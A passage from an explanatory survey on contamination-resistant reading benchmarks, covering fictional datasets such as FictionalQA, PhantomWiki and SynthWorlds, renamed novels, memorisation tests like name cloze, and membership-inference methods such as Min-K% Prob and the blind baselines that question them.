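Accuracy rose, most of all for the larger models. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B trained on documents covering two-thirds of the events, and its accuracy on questions about those events rose from 31.9% to 45.3%. A small Llama model that trained only on the web text did not improve, so the fictional documents must have caused the gain.

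However, Llama 3.1 8B also improved on questions about events it had not trained on, from 30.5% to 43.4%. This gain of 12.9 points was nearly as large as the 13.4-point gain for events in its training data. If the model had mainly learned individual facts, it should have improved much less on the events it had not trained on. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suspect that it partly learned the general style of the data, including what a typical answer looks like.

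Weak answer options probably contributed to this. A small model chose the wrong options from the answers to other questions, often poorly. One question asks who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon. The options are "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright", and only the last is a person. "Western and Eastern" was an option in almost a third of all questions, and Llama 3.1 8B often chose it before training. Of the questions about events it wasn't trained on that the model got right only after training, it had originally answered 30% with "Western and Eastern". It could learn to reject this phrase without knowing anything about the event.

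That isn't the whole explanation, because the model also improved on questions where it had not made this mistake at first. The researchers checked whether the training documents shared unusually many words and names with the documents behind the newly correct answers, and found that they did not.

A comparison between two training sets of about 1,000 documents each gives better evidence of factual learning. One set had ten documents on each event, while the other had all 15 documents on two-thirds of the events. Accuracy rose more with the set that covered every event. Both sets showed the models a similar amount of the style, so the difference probably comes from the facts.

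Models also learned the facts faster from some forms of text than from others. Training on fact sheets alone raised accuracy the least, even though fact sheets state the facts most directly and the models had memorised them almost completely. Mixed collections of full documents worked best, and leaving out all the news articles or all the blog posts made little difference. The mixed collections may have worked better because their wording was more varied, or because they contained more texts. The fact-sheet training set had only about 66 items, which the models saw repeatedly. Either way, a model may learn fewer answers from one copy of a story than from many different accounts of it, which is another reason to worry about reviews and study guides.

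### PhantomWiki, a world made by rules

*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) generates articles about invented people without using a language model. A program builds random family trees and friendships, and gives each person a date of birth, a job and a hobby. It then puts these facts into templates to make short articles, with sentences such as "The job of David is a farmer." The researchers had also tried using Llama 3.3 70B to write the articles, but it introduced factual errors.

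The program also generates the questions by combining phrases according to a grammar. One example is "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" For each question, the program also writes a query in Prolog, a logic programming language. The query returns every correct answer, so no person or model has to check the answers. The program can create a world of 10,000 people in about 20 seconds, so a tester can use a new world for every evaluation.

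In early 2025, GPT-4o scored only 50.7 out of 100 on questions about an invented world of 50 people, even though the articles about that world fitted easily into its prompt. The measure penalises both missing and wrong answers. Models answered questions with few steps almost perfectly but failed on those that involved long chains of relationships. Memory could hardly have helped them, because the program draws the facts at random.

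This approach makes the texts less realistic. PhantomWiki's articles average about 160 tokens, and its people have relatives and hobbies but no motives, disputes or histories. A model never has to interpret a hint or weigh one account against another. Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *PhantomEnvironments*, acknowledge that such worlds lack Wikipedia's rich language and range of rare topics. Roig (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, uses templates for business documents such as leases, and claims only that a system that fails on them will also fail on real documents. Roig doesn't claim that a system that succeeds on them will do well in practice.

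Still, practice on these simple worlds seems to build a useful skill. Kabra and colleagues trained small models to search PhantomWiki articles for answers, then tested them on questions about real Wikipedia articles. Qwen2.5 7B's score on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, rose from 44.2 to 64.1, although the training data contained no real facts. A developer can therefore also raise a model's PhantomWiki score by training it on other worlds, even if every test uses a new one.

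### Whether models can predict machine-written stories

The main objection to NeoQA and FictionalQA is that GPT-4o generated their invented details from patterns in its training data. Other models, especially other OpenAI models, have learned many of the same patterns and might easily guess these details.

Glockner and colleagues found some evidence for this. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a sample of NeoQA questions with four options and no articles, so random guessing would score 25%. It got 24.4% of the time-span questions right but 53.6% of the multi-hop questions. They found no obvious clues in the questions or options, and suggest that GPT-4 Turbo benefited because its word probabilities are similar to those of GPT-4o, which wrote the data.

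However, people could probably guess some of these answers too. One question is about which issue raised by a clinic administrator an app could help with. The correct option is about slow responses to norovirus outbreaks, while the other three concern privacy experts, public opinion about privacy and encryption. A reader who has never seen the story might well choose the only medical option. If this is the usual reason for the high score, all strong models should do about equally well without the articles. If the reason is similarity to GPT-4o, other OpenAI models should do better than other companies' models. The researchers ran this test only on GPT-4 Turbo, so the results fit both explanations.

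Studies of other machine-written tests have found that models have an advantage on tests they wrote themselves. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write mathematics and language-understanding benchmarks. Models generally did better on their own benchmarks than their results on human-made ones would predict. The researchers attribute 67% of this advantage in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong answer keys, because a model tends to repeat the mistakes it made when writing the key. They attribute 15% in mathematics and 9% in language understanding to familiar style.

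Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, asked three models to write texts for translation tests and to vary the topics and styles. When an independent program scored the translations, each model ranked slightly higher on its own texts than on the others', by 0.09 to 0.24 of a place out of three. The advantage was larger when the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations. The texts were in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, in which the models wrote repetitively. The researchers consider such model-specific patterns minimal in languages with plenty of training data. NeoQA is in English and needs no judge, so this kind of advantage is probably small there.

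Wrong answer keys are a more serious risk for NeoQA. Its filter keeps a question only if GPT-4o's answer matches the key that GPT-4o itself wrote, so it cannot catch a mistake the model makes twice. The filter also removes questions that are too hard for GPT-4o, which could make the benchmark easier for that model than for others. Human annotators agreed with the key on all 100 multi-hop questions and 49 of 50 time-span questions. Their check reduces the concern about wrong keys, but it does not address the possible bias in GPT-4o's favour.

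FictionalQA tries to remove predictable questions by filtering out those that GPT-4o can answer without the document. But GPT-4o wrote its own answers in that test, and the multiple-choice versions gave models new ways to guess. Llama 3.1 8B scored above 30% before training on any of the documents. The 2026 version of FictionalQA includes new options that GPT-5 mini wrote with access to the documents, but the published experiments still use the old options.

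NeoQA instead penalises guessing by removing a fact needed to answer some of the questions. A model that guesses from general plausibility will often give the same answer anyway and lose credit. When given the articles, GPT-4 Turbo got 88% of the answerable multi-hop questions right, but it recognised only about a quarter of those with a missing fact as unanswerable. Together, these results suggest that the 88% does not reflect careful reading.

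Yuan and colleagues reduce the advantage by combining several models' questions and having the models rephrase and check one another's work. This raised the results' average correlation with those of human-made benchmarks from 0.66 to 0.83. It would help less with details that all the models find plausible. A designer could choose those details at random, as well as the plot. For example, GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered a question about the percentage increase in voter turnout without the articles. The options were 15%, 28%, 35% and 45%, and GPT-4o had made up the correct figure, 35%. If a program had picked the answer at random from the four options, no model could have beaten chance without reading the article.

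## Changing the names in known texts

Benchmark designers can change the names in an existing novel or set of facts so that a memorised answer, such as "Quirrell", no longer matches the answer key. This is easier than inventing a whole story, but it works only if the model can't connect the altered text with the original.

### Altered novels

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this approach for *∞Bench* (InfiniteBench), a set of tests with inputs averaging about 200,000 tokens. Annotators replaced the names of prominent entities in each novel, such as the main characters, with unrelated ones, and made the same changes in the questions and answers. The researchers call the results "fake novels".

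Changing a name alters an answer only if the answer contains that name. Two of InfiniteBench's sample questions are about how much money a character spent on lunch in total and what colour a character's dress was at a second meeting. Both answers are the same in the altered novel as in the original, so a model that recognises the book and has memorised the scene can still answer correctly.

*XL2Bench* (Ni, Cai and colleagues, 2024) altered novels in three ways and kept each version separate. For the first version, a language model translated Chinese novels into English and English ones into Chinese. For the second, a model listed names, places and times and proposed replacements, which the researchers substituted throughout the book and its questions. For the third, they inserted an unrelated short story as an extra chapter, introduced it with a sentence saying that the novel would pause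 for a new story, and added questions about it. Inserting a story leaves the questions about the rest of the novel unchanged, so a model can still answer them from memory.

Ni and colleagues compared the versions on one open-weight model, InternLM2-Chat-20B. Its question-answering score on Chinese novels was 9.8 out of 100 for the originals, 5.1 after translation, 6.5 with replaced details and 3.4 with the extra story. On questions about relationships between characters, its score fell from 28.9 for the originals to between 13.9 and 17.7 for the altered versions. Its accuracy at counting chapters hardly changed. Ni and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that the alterations reduce the effect of contamination.

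The alterations may also have made the novels harder to read. If a program replaces a character's full name but misses a nickname, the character will seem to be two people. Most of the scores measure word overlap with a reference answer, which isn't comparable between Chinese and English. A fairer test would make the same changes to novels that the model can't have seen. If the model's scores fell just as much on those, the changes themselves would have caused the drop, rather than the loss of memorised answers.

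### Why a model can still recognise the book

When Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from InfiniteBench's altered novels, the model recognised the originals and identified the changed names. They mention this only in a footnote and don't say how many excerpts they tried, but it shows that changing names doesn't always stop a model from recognising the original, which the method's designers hoped to prevent.

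Names are a small part of what makes a book recognisable. Suppose a designer renames Santiago, the fisherman in Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, and moves him from the Gulf Stream to an invented sea. The story still has an old man who goes 84 days without catching a fish, a boy who feels sorry for him, and a huge marlin. Any plot summary of the original describes the same events. The sentences are also unchanged apart from the names, so a model that has memorised parts of the text can still recognise them.

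Once a model has recognised the book, it only has to match each new name to the old one to answer from memory. This is easy with the text in the prompt, because each character still does and says the same things. Rewording every sentence would hide the style but not the plot, and models can recognise some famous books even in translation. Changing the plot as well would more or less mean writing a new story.

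### Two versions of the same facts

In *SYNTHWORLDS*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by starting from facts instead of a finished text, so there is no famous plot or prose to recognise. They generated two sets of short encyclopedia-style pages that differ only in names and dates. One set uses the real names of people, places and organisations, and the other uses invented names.

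There are two sets, one with invented facts and one about real entities, because a low score on invented facts alone is hard to interpret. The questions may require too much reasoning, or the model may lack background knowledge that it normally relies on. If the same model does much better on the same questions about real entities, the difficulty of the reasoning can't fully explain the low score.

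The facts come from Wikidata, a public database in which each fact links two things, such as Ryan Reynolds and his birthplace, Vancouver. A program starts from the subjects of popular Wikipedia pages and follows links outwards for 11 rounds. It gives priority to rarer kinds of link, because common ones such as "located in" would otherwise dominate. It then keeps only the part of the network where everything has at least 19 links.

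The language model GPT-4o-mini invents the new names. A city's new name must suit a city without hinting at the original. "Torioka" would be a poor replacement for Tokyo because it still sounds Japanese. Related names must change together, so if Vancouver becomes Metronis, the explorer George Vancouver becomes Altheon Metronis. The program also moves every date forward by 39 years, which preserves the order of events and the time between them.

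GPT-5-mini then writes a page from each set of renamed facts. It writes this version before the one with real names because it has no memorised details about the invented names to add. It also tags each name with an identification number so that it can put the real names back without changing the rest of the page. In one pair, the science-fiction writer Robert Silverberg, born in Brooklyn in 1935, becomes Yardley Raleth Quor, born in Myrthwood in 1974. The collection has 6,290 pages in each version, averaging about 240 tokens.

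Gu and colleagues also checked whether a model could recognise the real subjects behind the new names. They told GPT-5-mini that each page described something real under a false name, asked it to guess what, and removed every page for which it guessed correctly. This check is stricter than the benchmark, in which nobody tells the model that the names are false. A designer who altered novels could run the same check, but might have to discard most of the famous ones.

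A stronger model might still identify some of the remaining pages, especially if it is given several linked ones together. For example, the date shift changes only the year. On the renamed page for Mumbai, the city stops being part of one state on 14 August 1986, 39 years after the last day of British rule in India. A model that checked for disguised pages could use such dates as clues.

The whole collection cost $372 in model usage fees, about half of it for the recognition check. Two researchers compared 798 facts with the pages written from them and found no contradictions.

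### One question in both worlds

Gu and colleagues wrote 1,200 questions in each version, each of which requires two to four facts from different pages. For example, answering "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" requires one fact to get from Reynolds to Vancouver and another to get from Vancouver to George Vancouver. In the renamed version, the question is about the city where Derek Veylan was born, and the same steps lead from Veylan to Metronis and then to Altheon Metronis.

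A model that isn't given the pages may have memorised both facts about Reynolds and answer correctly. It has memorised nothing about Derek Veylan, so it can only guess. With the right pages in the prompt, it can answer either question by following the same two steps.

The score for each answer is F1, which measures how well its words match the answer key. Suppose a model finds out that Veylan was born in Metronis but not who gave the city its name, and answers just "Metronis". Its only word is correct, so its precision is 1. It has given one of the two words in "Altheon Metronis", so its recall is 1/2. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

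F1 = 2 × (1 × 1/2) / (1 + 1/2) = 0.67

A model can get two-thirds of the credit with half the facts because the renaming rules keep related names alike. The same shortcut works for "Vancouver", so it shouldn't favour either version.

Gu and colleagues define the knowledge advantage gap as a model's average score on the real version minus its average score on the renamed version:

knowledge advantage gap = P(real) − P(renamed)

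A gap of zero means that knowing about the real entities gave the model no net benefit. The model may still have reasoned poorly and done equally badly on both versions.

### When knowing the real facts helps

The researchers measured the gap under four conditions, starting with a closed-book test. With one search, a retrieval program gave the model the pages from the collection that seemed most relevant. With repeated searches, the program searched again after each step of reasoning the model wrote. In the last condition, the model received all the pages it needed plus enough irrelevant ones to make ten. Each cell in the table gives the F1 score out of 100 for the real version, then the renamed version, with the gap in brackets.

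| Model | Closed-book | One search | Repeated searches | All needed pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6 / 0.2 (21.4) | 49.8 / 24.4 (25.4) | 54.3 / 38.1 (16.2) | 88.1 / 90.1 (−2.0) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.4 / 0.6 (18.8) | 37.3 / 17.2 (20.1) | 46.8 / 38.3 (8.5) | 75.4 / 80.3 (−4.9) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.1 / 1.6 (15.5) | 41.0 / 20.2 (20.8) | 30.7 / 18.4 (12.3) | 66.4 / 76.7 (−10.3) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.6 / 1.8 (19.8) | 43.5 / 22.1 (21.5) | 38.3 / 23.6 (14.7) | 73.6 / 82.8 (−9.2) |

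In the closed-book test, models scored about 20 on the real version, an advantage they had before reading anything. They scored close to zero on the renamed version, so the new names prevent them from answering from memory.

Letting the models run a single search slightly widened this advantage for all four, partly because the search itself worked better with real names. For GPT-5-mini, the top five results included 56% of the needed pages in the real version, compared with 45% in the renamed one. The retrieval program uses language models to index and search the pages, so it can probably link Reynolds to Vancouver even though the question doesn't name the city, but it can't link Veylan to Metronis. If a search misses a page about a real place, the model may also remember what was on it.

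Repeated searches helped GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash much more on the renamed version than on the real one. Once a model has read that Veylan was born in Metronis, it can search for Metronis by name. Gemini's score on the renamed version rose from 17.2 to 38.3. The gap also narrowed for the two gpt-oss models, but mainly because their scores on the real version fell. Gu and colleagues report that these models had difficulty with the format the method required.

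When the prompt included all the needed pages, the advantage of real names disappeared. GPT-5-mini did about equally well on both versions, and the other three models did better with invented names. The researchers suggest that memorised facts about the real world interfere with reading the pages. For example, one question ends by asking which conflict the German emperor William I took part in, and the answer key gives the Napoleonic Wars. A model that associates him with the Franco-Prussian War might give that answer instead, but it would have no such association with an invented name.

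A second task gives similar evidence about searching. A model starts on one page and has to reach another by clicking links, in at most 30 steps. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, it succeeded in 50.8% of the real cases and 19.8% of the renamed ones. When it could also read the pages, these figures rose to 52.3% and 30.6%. The text made little difference with real names, presumably because the model already knew much of what it needed.

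The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. One model, looking for the Brussels metropolitan area, wrote that Ghent is in Belgium, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. In the real version, when GPT-5-mini could see only the links, 48% of its steps included at least one name that was not on any page it had visited. When it could read the pages, 35% did.

In these experiments, recall mostly helped models find information and fill in what they hadn't found. It didn't help them combine facts from pages they already had. The models are from 2025, so the size of the gap may be different for current ones.

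### From short pages to novels

A test like NoCha gives the model the whole book, so it most resembles the condition with all the needed pages. If the result from that condition carried over, a model that had seen a novel in training would do no better on it than on a new one. Claude 3 Opus fits this pattern, since it got half the pairs right on both the classics and the new books.

But recall could be more useful in reading a novel than in reading ten SynthWorlds pages. Ten of those pages come to about 2,400 tokens, while the average NoCha book has 127,000, and remembering the plot could help a model find the relevant scenes in that much text. The SynthWorlds pages also state their facts outright, whereas a novel often only implies them. A model that has learned from a study guide why a character lied doesn't have to work it out from the dialogue.

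Ni and colleagues' experiment is closer to the situation in question, since InternLM2-Chat-20B had text from the novels in its prompt and still did worse after the researchers changed the names. However, the Chinese novels averaged roughly 570,000 characters, and the researchers cut the middle out of any text that was too long for a model. Many of the novels were probably too long for this one, so it would have had to answer without part of the book. SynthWorlds suggests that recall helps most when information is missing.

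Giving models complete novels in original and renamed versions would be a more direct test. But a model that recognised the renamed version could use its memory on both, so the difference between its scores would understate how much memory helps. SynthWorlds could measure this difference because it could discard the pages a model recognised.

### New questions about known books

Another way to use a famous novel is to leave the text unchanged and ask about something nobody has written about before. *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) contains 795 short backstories for characters in 13 known books, including *Rebecca* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*. A model has to judge whether each backstory is consistent with the book. The prompt names both the book and the character.

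GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the backstories, and four people who knew the books well labelled them. In one, Faria, the old prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, travels to Goa as a Jesuit, secretly studies an Indian medical text and becomes an expert on poisons. The annotators marked this as a contradiction because Faria never shows this expertise in the novel. According to Yu and colleagues, 88% of the backstories require evidence from more than one part of the book.

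GPT-4o answered about 100 questions from each of several benchmarks without seeing the source text, as a test of how much memory could contribute. The last column of the table shows where its score fell between random guessing and the human score.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | GPT-4o without the text | People | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniteBench, multiple choice | 25 | 77 | 100 (assumed) | 69% |
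| NoCha, public claims | 50 | 80.2 | 97 | 64% |
| NarrativeQA | 7.1 | 36.1 | 64.3 | 51% |
| DetectiveQA | 25 | 50.5 | 94 | 37% |
| PRELUDE | 50 | 56 | 82 | 19% |

The InfiniteBench result is a second reason to doubt that changing names is enough. GPT-4o scored 77% without the novels and only 85% with the most relevant passages. Yu and colleagues don't say whether their prompts gave the novels' titles, which would have identified the books despite the changed names. Some of the answer options may also have been easy to guess. Either way, a high score on these questions is weak evidence that a model has read the text.

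GPT-4o's 80.2% is for single claims in the public NoCha set, which covers the four classics. If its verdicts on the two claims in a pair were independent, it would get about 64% of pairs right, not far below the 73% (11 out of 15) it got on *The Great Gatsby* when given the whole book. So GPT-4o seems able to judge even NoCha's detailed claims about famous books from memory, which may explain much of its good result on *Gatsby*.

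GPT-4o did little better than chance on PRELUDE, but this probably understates how well a model can do from memory. GPT-4o wrote some of the backstories, under instructions not to contradict the book. If it got a detail wrong when writing, it would probably make the same mistake when judging. Without the text, it did tend to call backstories consistent too often. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of them, got 68.7% right without the text on a sample of 100, compared with 82% for people.

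A new question rules out a memorised answer, but a model can still remember the book and use it as evidence. If a model knows from training how Mrs Danvers behaves throughout *Rebecca*, it can judge an invented childhood for her without being given the text. PRELUDE therefore tests whether a model can reason about a story, but the model may be remembering the story from training instead of reading it in the prompt.

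Adding passages from the books made little difference. On the same sample, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 62.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell to 63.3%. The passages came to about 20,000 tokens from books averaging 408,000, so the search may have missed relevant evidence. The researchers didn't test the models with whole books, so it is unclear how much a full reading would add to what the models remembered.

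Yu and colleagues also checked the models' explanations. In its most accurate run without the text, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a correct answer with valid reasoning for 43% of the backstories, compared with 79% for people. In one example, a model rightly rejected a backstory in which a minor officer gives the warrior Taishi Ci a famous work on military strategy. The annotators rejected it because both men in *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* are fighters who show no interest in strategy. The model's explanation was that the officer had no connection with Beihai, although he fights for Beihai's forces in the novel.

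## Testing whether a model has already seen a text

Recent dates, unpublished manuscripts and invented names all make it less likely that a model was trained on a text, but a designer can also test the model itself. These tests, which researchers call membership inference, use a model's behaviour or token probabilities to judge whether a given text was in its training data. Some need only a prompt, so anyone can run them on any chatbot. Others need the probability the model gives to each token, which developers don't always provide.

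### Tests that need only a prompt

In a book identification test, the tester shows the model a passage and asks for the title and author. In a name cloze, the tester removes a character's name from a short passage and asks the model to supply it. In a continuation test, the usual check for verbatim memorisation, the tester gives the model the start of a passage and asks for the rest.

Naming a book and continuing a passage from it require different kinds of memory. A model may name a book because it learned the characters' names from a review, but it can't continue a long passage word for word without having memorised the wording. The continuation has to be long to count as evidence, because a short match may be a common phrase (any model will follow "once upon a" with "time") or the model may have put it together from words in the prompt. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions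 about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

### Which books GPT-4 knew in 2023

Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) used name cloze in *Speak, Memory* to test which books ChatGPT and GPT-4 had memorised. They took 100 passages from each of 571 works of English-language fiction published between 1749 and 2020. Each passage was 40 to 60 tokens long and contained only one name, so no other name could serve as a clue. In a passage from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, someone and his family go to the farm after heavy rains with baskets of seed-yams, hoes and machetes. GPT-4 correctly filled in the missing name, "Okonkwo".

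One of the researchers took the test with the same instructions and got 0%. Always answering "Mary", the most common name, would score 0.6%. GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% on the first Harry Potter novel and 72% on *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. It averaged 24.4% on pre-1923 novels and 23.5% on science fiction and fantasy, but only 3.3% on bestsellers and 2.0% on English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain.

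GPT-4 may have scored 98% without remembering 98 separate sentences. Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues point out in *OWL* (2025) that common names such as Alice appear too often in these passages. A model that recognises the book can answer "Alice" every time and usually be right.

A high score doesn't prove that the model trained on the complete book. Chang and colleagues searched the web for short phrases from each book and found that GPT-4 did better on books whose phrases appeared more often. The rank correlation with the number of Google results was 0.74 for books from before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones. Many of the pages with phrases from copyrighted books were on sites such as Goodreads, where readers post quotations, and LitCharts, which publishes study guides. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell what was in the training data, but argue that familiarity with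 a book is enough to contaminate a test.

They also checked whether familiarity with a book helped GPT-4 with two other tasks, by comparing the 10% of books with the highest name cloze scores and the 10% with the lowest. In the first task, GPT-4 read a 250-word passage and estimated when the book was first published. Its estimates were off by an average of 0.6 years for the high-scoring books and 14.5 years for the low-scoring ones. This probably doesn't reflect a better understanding of the prose, since GPT-4 could recall the date if it recognised a passage from, for example, *Pride and Prejudice*.

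The second task was to estimate how much time passes within the passage, which no encyclopedia records. The rank correlation between GPT-4's estimates and human ones was 0.50 for the best-known books and 0.27 for the least-known, but with about 57 books in each group, this difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers compared the top and bottom 20% of books, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.47 and 0.46. Memory clearly helped GPT-4 with a fact about the book, but there is little evidence that it helped with a question about the passage in the prompt. SynthWorlds later found something similar. Knowing the real facts gave models no advantage once they had all the pages they needed.

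### Recognising books in new translations

Srivastava and colleagues tested whether models can recognise a book in a language they can't have read it in. They took passages from 20 well-known English novels and matched them with published translations into Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. They then machine-translated the passages into six more languages, including Sesotho, Yoruba and Tahitian, for which they had searched for translations of the books and found none.

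The same tests, run on books published in 2024, measure how often a model would be right by luck. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on the 20 novels. Its last column gives the chance level, which combines the results of all the models tested.

| Test | English originals | Published translations | New translations | Books from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the title and author | 92.3% | 83.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% |
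| Name cloze | 38.6% | 19.7% | 6.3% | 1.5% |

GPT-4o named the book for 69.4% of the newly translated passages, which can't be luck. Its name cloze score on the same translations is much closer to chance, and its chance level may be higher than the combined figure. A tester who used only name cloze might have concluded that GPT-4o barely knew these novels. GPT-4's score of 3.3% on bestsellers could mislead in the same way.

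The chance level matters even more for continuation tests. Srivastava and colleagues scored continuations out of 100 by their overlap with the original text, and the models averaged 18.7 on the 2024 books. Without that comparison, a tester might take a score of 18 on another book as a sign that the model had memorised it.

Names greatly helped the models recognise the novels. When the researchers hid the character's name, the models' average accuracy at naming the book fell from 63.8% to 33.6% on the English originals and from 36.5% to 6.7% on the new translations. Scrambling the word order had less effect, lowering accuracy on translated passages by 3 to 8 points. The models still identified a third of the English passages without the name, which is further evidence that changing the names in a famous novel doesn't disguise it. These passages averaged only about 65 tokens, and accuracy rose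 with length, so models may recognise a novel more easily in a reading test that supplies the whole book.

### Screening stories for a 2026 study

*ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these tests to screen new stories for a study of role play. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played the characters from partway through a story, and the researchers compared the result with the author's ending. The comparison would have been invalid if a model had already seen that ending.

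Zhang and colleagues used 20 English short stories published in magazines in 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts. The magazine stories might not have been new to every model. Google published the model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the six models, in August 2026, so a story from January could have been in its training data. The researchers therefore ran five tests on every story with every model.

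| Test | What the model receives | What it has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The first 300 words | The name of the work |
| Name cloze | A 50-word passage with one name missing | The name |
| Continuation | A 60-word extract | The exact words that follow |
| Ending | The title and a synopsis of the setup | The ending |
| Title | The title, author and magazine | Any knowledge of the story |

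The ending test is the closest to a reading benchmark because it looks for factual memorisation.

The researchers kept a story only if no test showed evidence that any of the six models had memorised it. A correct answer did not always count as evidence. They reviewed each warning by hand and concluded that all were false alarms. Some came from names that are easy to guess. Others came from scene headings, which drama scripts repeat at the start of every scene, so a model can continue them correctly without having seen the script. A few came from technical faults and disappeared when the researchers reran the test. They replaced one story because any model could guess its missing names, and the replacement passed all five tests.

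They also kept scripts whose endings a model could predict from genre conventions, because such a prediction doesn't require memory. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a designer who plans to ask how a story ends should be stricter.

A researcher who reviews warnings by hand and expects a story to be unseen may be too quick to dismiss a correct answer as a lucky guess. As a safeguard, the researcher could give the same passage to a model released before the story was written. If the older model fills in the same name, the name can be guessed from the passage.

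### Tests that use token probabilities

Training raises the probabilities a model gives to the tokens in its training texts, so high probabilities can be a sign that it has seen a text, even if it can't recite it. The obvious measure is the average log-probability of all the tokens, but this can hide the difference between seen and unseen texts because most tokens in a passage are common words that are easy to predict in any text.

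Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, therefore use only the least likely tokens. Their method, Min-K% Prob, assumes that an unseen text will contain a few words the model finds very surprising, while a text from the training data will contain fewer. The score is the average log-probability of the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

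Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers only the selected tokens, and E is their number. Each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it. The researchers found that k = 20 worked best.

The sentence "The turtle pulled all the pudding off the shelves." has ten tokens if each word and the full stop count as one, so a k of 20 selects the two least likely. A model that has never seen the story might give "turtle" a probability of 0.002, "pudding" 0.01, and every other token a higher probability. The natural logarithms of these two probabilities are −6.21 and −4.61, so the score, their average, is −5.41. A model that has trained on the story many times might give the two words probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, for a score of −1.96. With a threshold of −4, the tester would classify the sentence as unseen by the first model and seen by the second.

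If both models give each of the other eight tokens a probability of 0.5, averaging all ten tokens would produce scores of −1.64 and −0.95. The difference between the models would shrink from 3.45 to 0.69, although neither model's knowledge of the story would have changed.

To test the method, Shi and colleagues needed texts they knew a model had or hadn't seen. Their first collection, WikiMIA, has 394 Wikipedia articles about events before 2017 and 394 about events in 2023 or later. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for averaging over all the tokens.

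Their second collection, later known as BookMIA, is closer to a reading benchmark. For the seen texts they used 50 books that ChatGPT had memorised, according to Chang and colleagues' results, and for the unseen texts, 50 books first published in 2023. They took 100 extracts of 512 words from each book and tested a version of GPT-3, on which Min-K% Prob reached an AUC of 0.88.

Some benchmark designers have since used the method to support claims that their material is new. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) does this in an appendix on detecting training data, but it states the rule backwards, classifying a text as unseen if its score is above the threshold. This may be only a slip in the write-up, but a tester who followed the rule as written would draw the wrong conclusion from every score.

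According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), the method also tends to classify unseen texts as training data if they consist of common words. It might therefore wrongly classify a new children's story with a small vocabulary, like those in MCTest, as training data.

### Telling old writing from new

All the seen books in BookMIA are older than all the unseen ones, so a detector could do well by telling old writing from new. A novel from 2023 may mention apps, slang and events that were rare or absent in GPT-3's training data. GPT-3 would assign those words a low probability, but it might not do the same for the words in an older novel, even one it had never seen.

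Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five detection methods on the Pythia models, whose training data is public, using seen and unseen texts of the same kinds. For most methods and kinds of text, the results were "near-random", a phrase that *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) quotes as a reason to look for better methods. The methods seemed to improve when Duan and colleagues took the unseen texts from later and later dates. They suggest that the difference in dates between seen and unseen texts explains the high scores Shi and colleagues reported.

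They also found that seen and unseen texts often share many phrases, which makes it less clear what "unseen" means. For example, a news report may be absent from the training data even though most of its sentences appear there in other reports.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) made the same objection with a simpler test. They built "blind" detectors, which use only the text and not the language model. For BookMIA, they trained a detector on 80% of the extracts to predict from the words alone whether a book was in the seen group. On the remaining extracts it reached an AUC of 0.914, higher than the 0.88 of Min-K% Prob. Because the detector did not use GPT-3, its success must come from differences between the two groups of books.

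Part of that success came from names, because extracts from the same book were in both parts of the data and the program could learn that "Harry" indicates a seen book. When the researchers kept each author's books together in one part, the AUC fell to 0.803. Min-K% Prob's 0.88 is higher, so it may also have detected some real trace of training. But if vocabulary alone is enough to reach 0.80, we can't tell from the 0.88 how strong that trace is.

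The same problem affected all eight collections that Das and colleagues examined. On WikiMIA, they looked for dates in each article and classified it as seen if none was from 2023 or later. With 5% of the unseen articles wrongly classified as seen, this rule found 52.3% of the seen ones, compared with 43.2% for the best published method.

Matching the dates more closely didn't fully solve the problem. In one collection, all the books were published between 1850 and 1910, but Project Gutenberg, a free online library, added the unseen ones later, after it had changed a link in its preface from ".htm" to ".html". That link distinguished them from the other books. Even texts from consecutive months differed. Scientific papers from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a file name used for a conference deadline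 that month.

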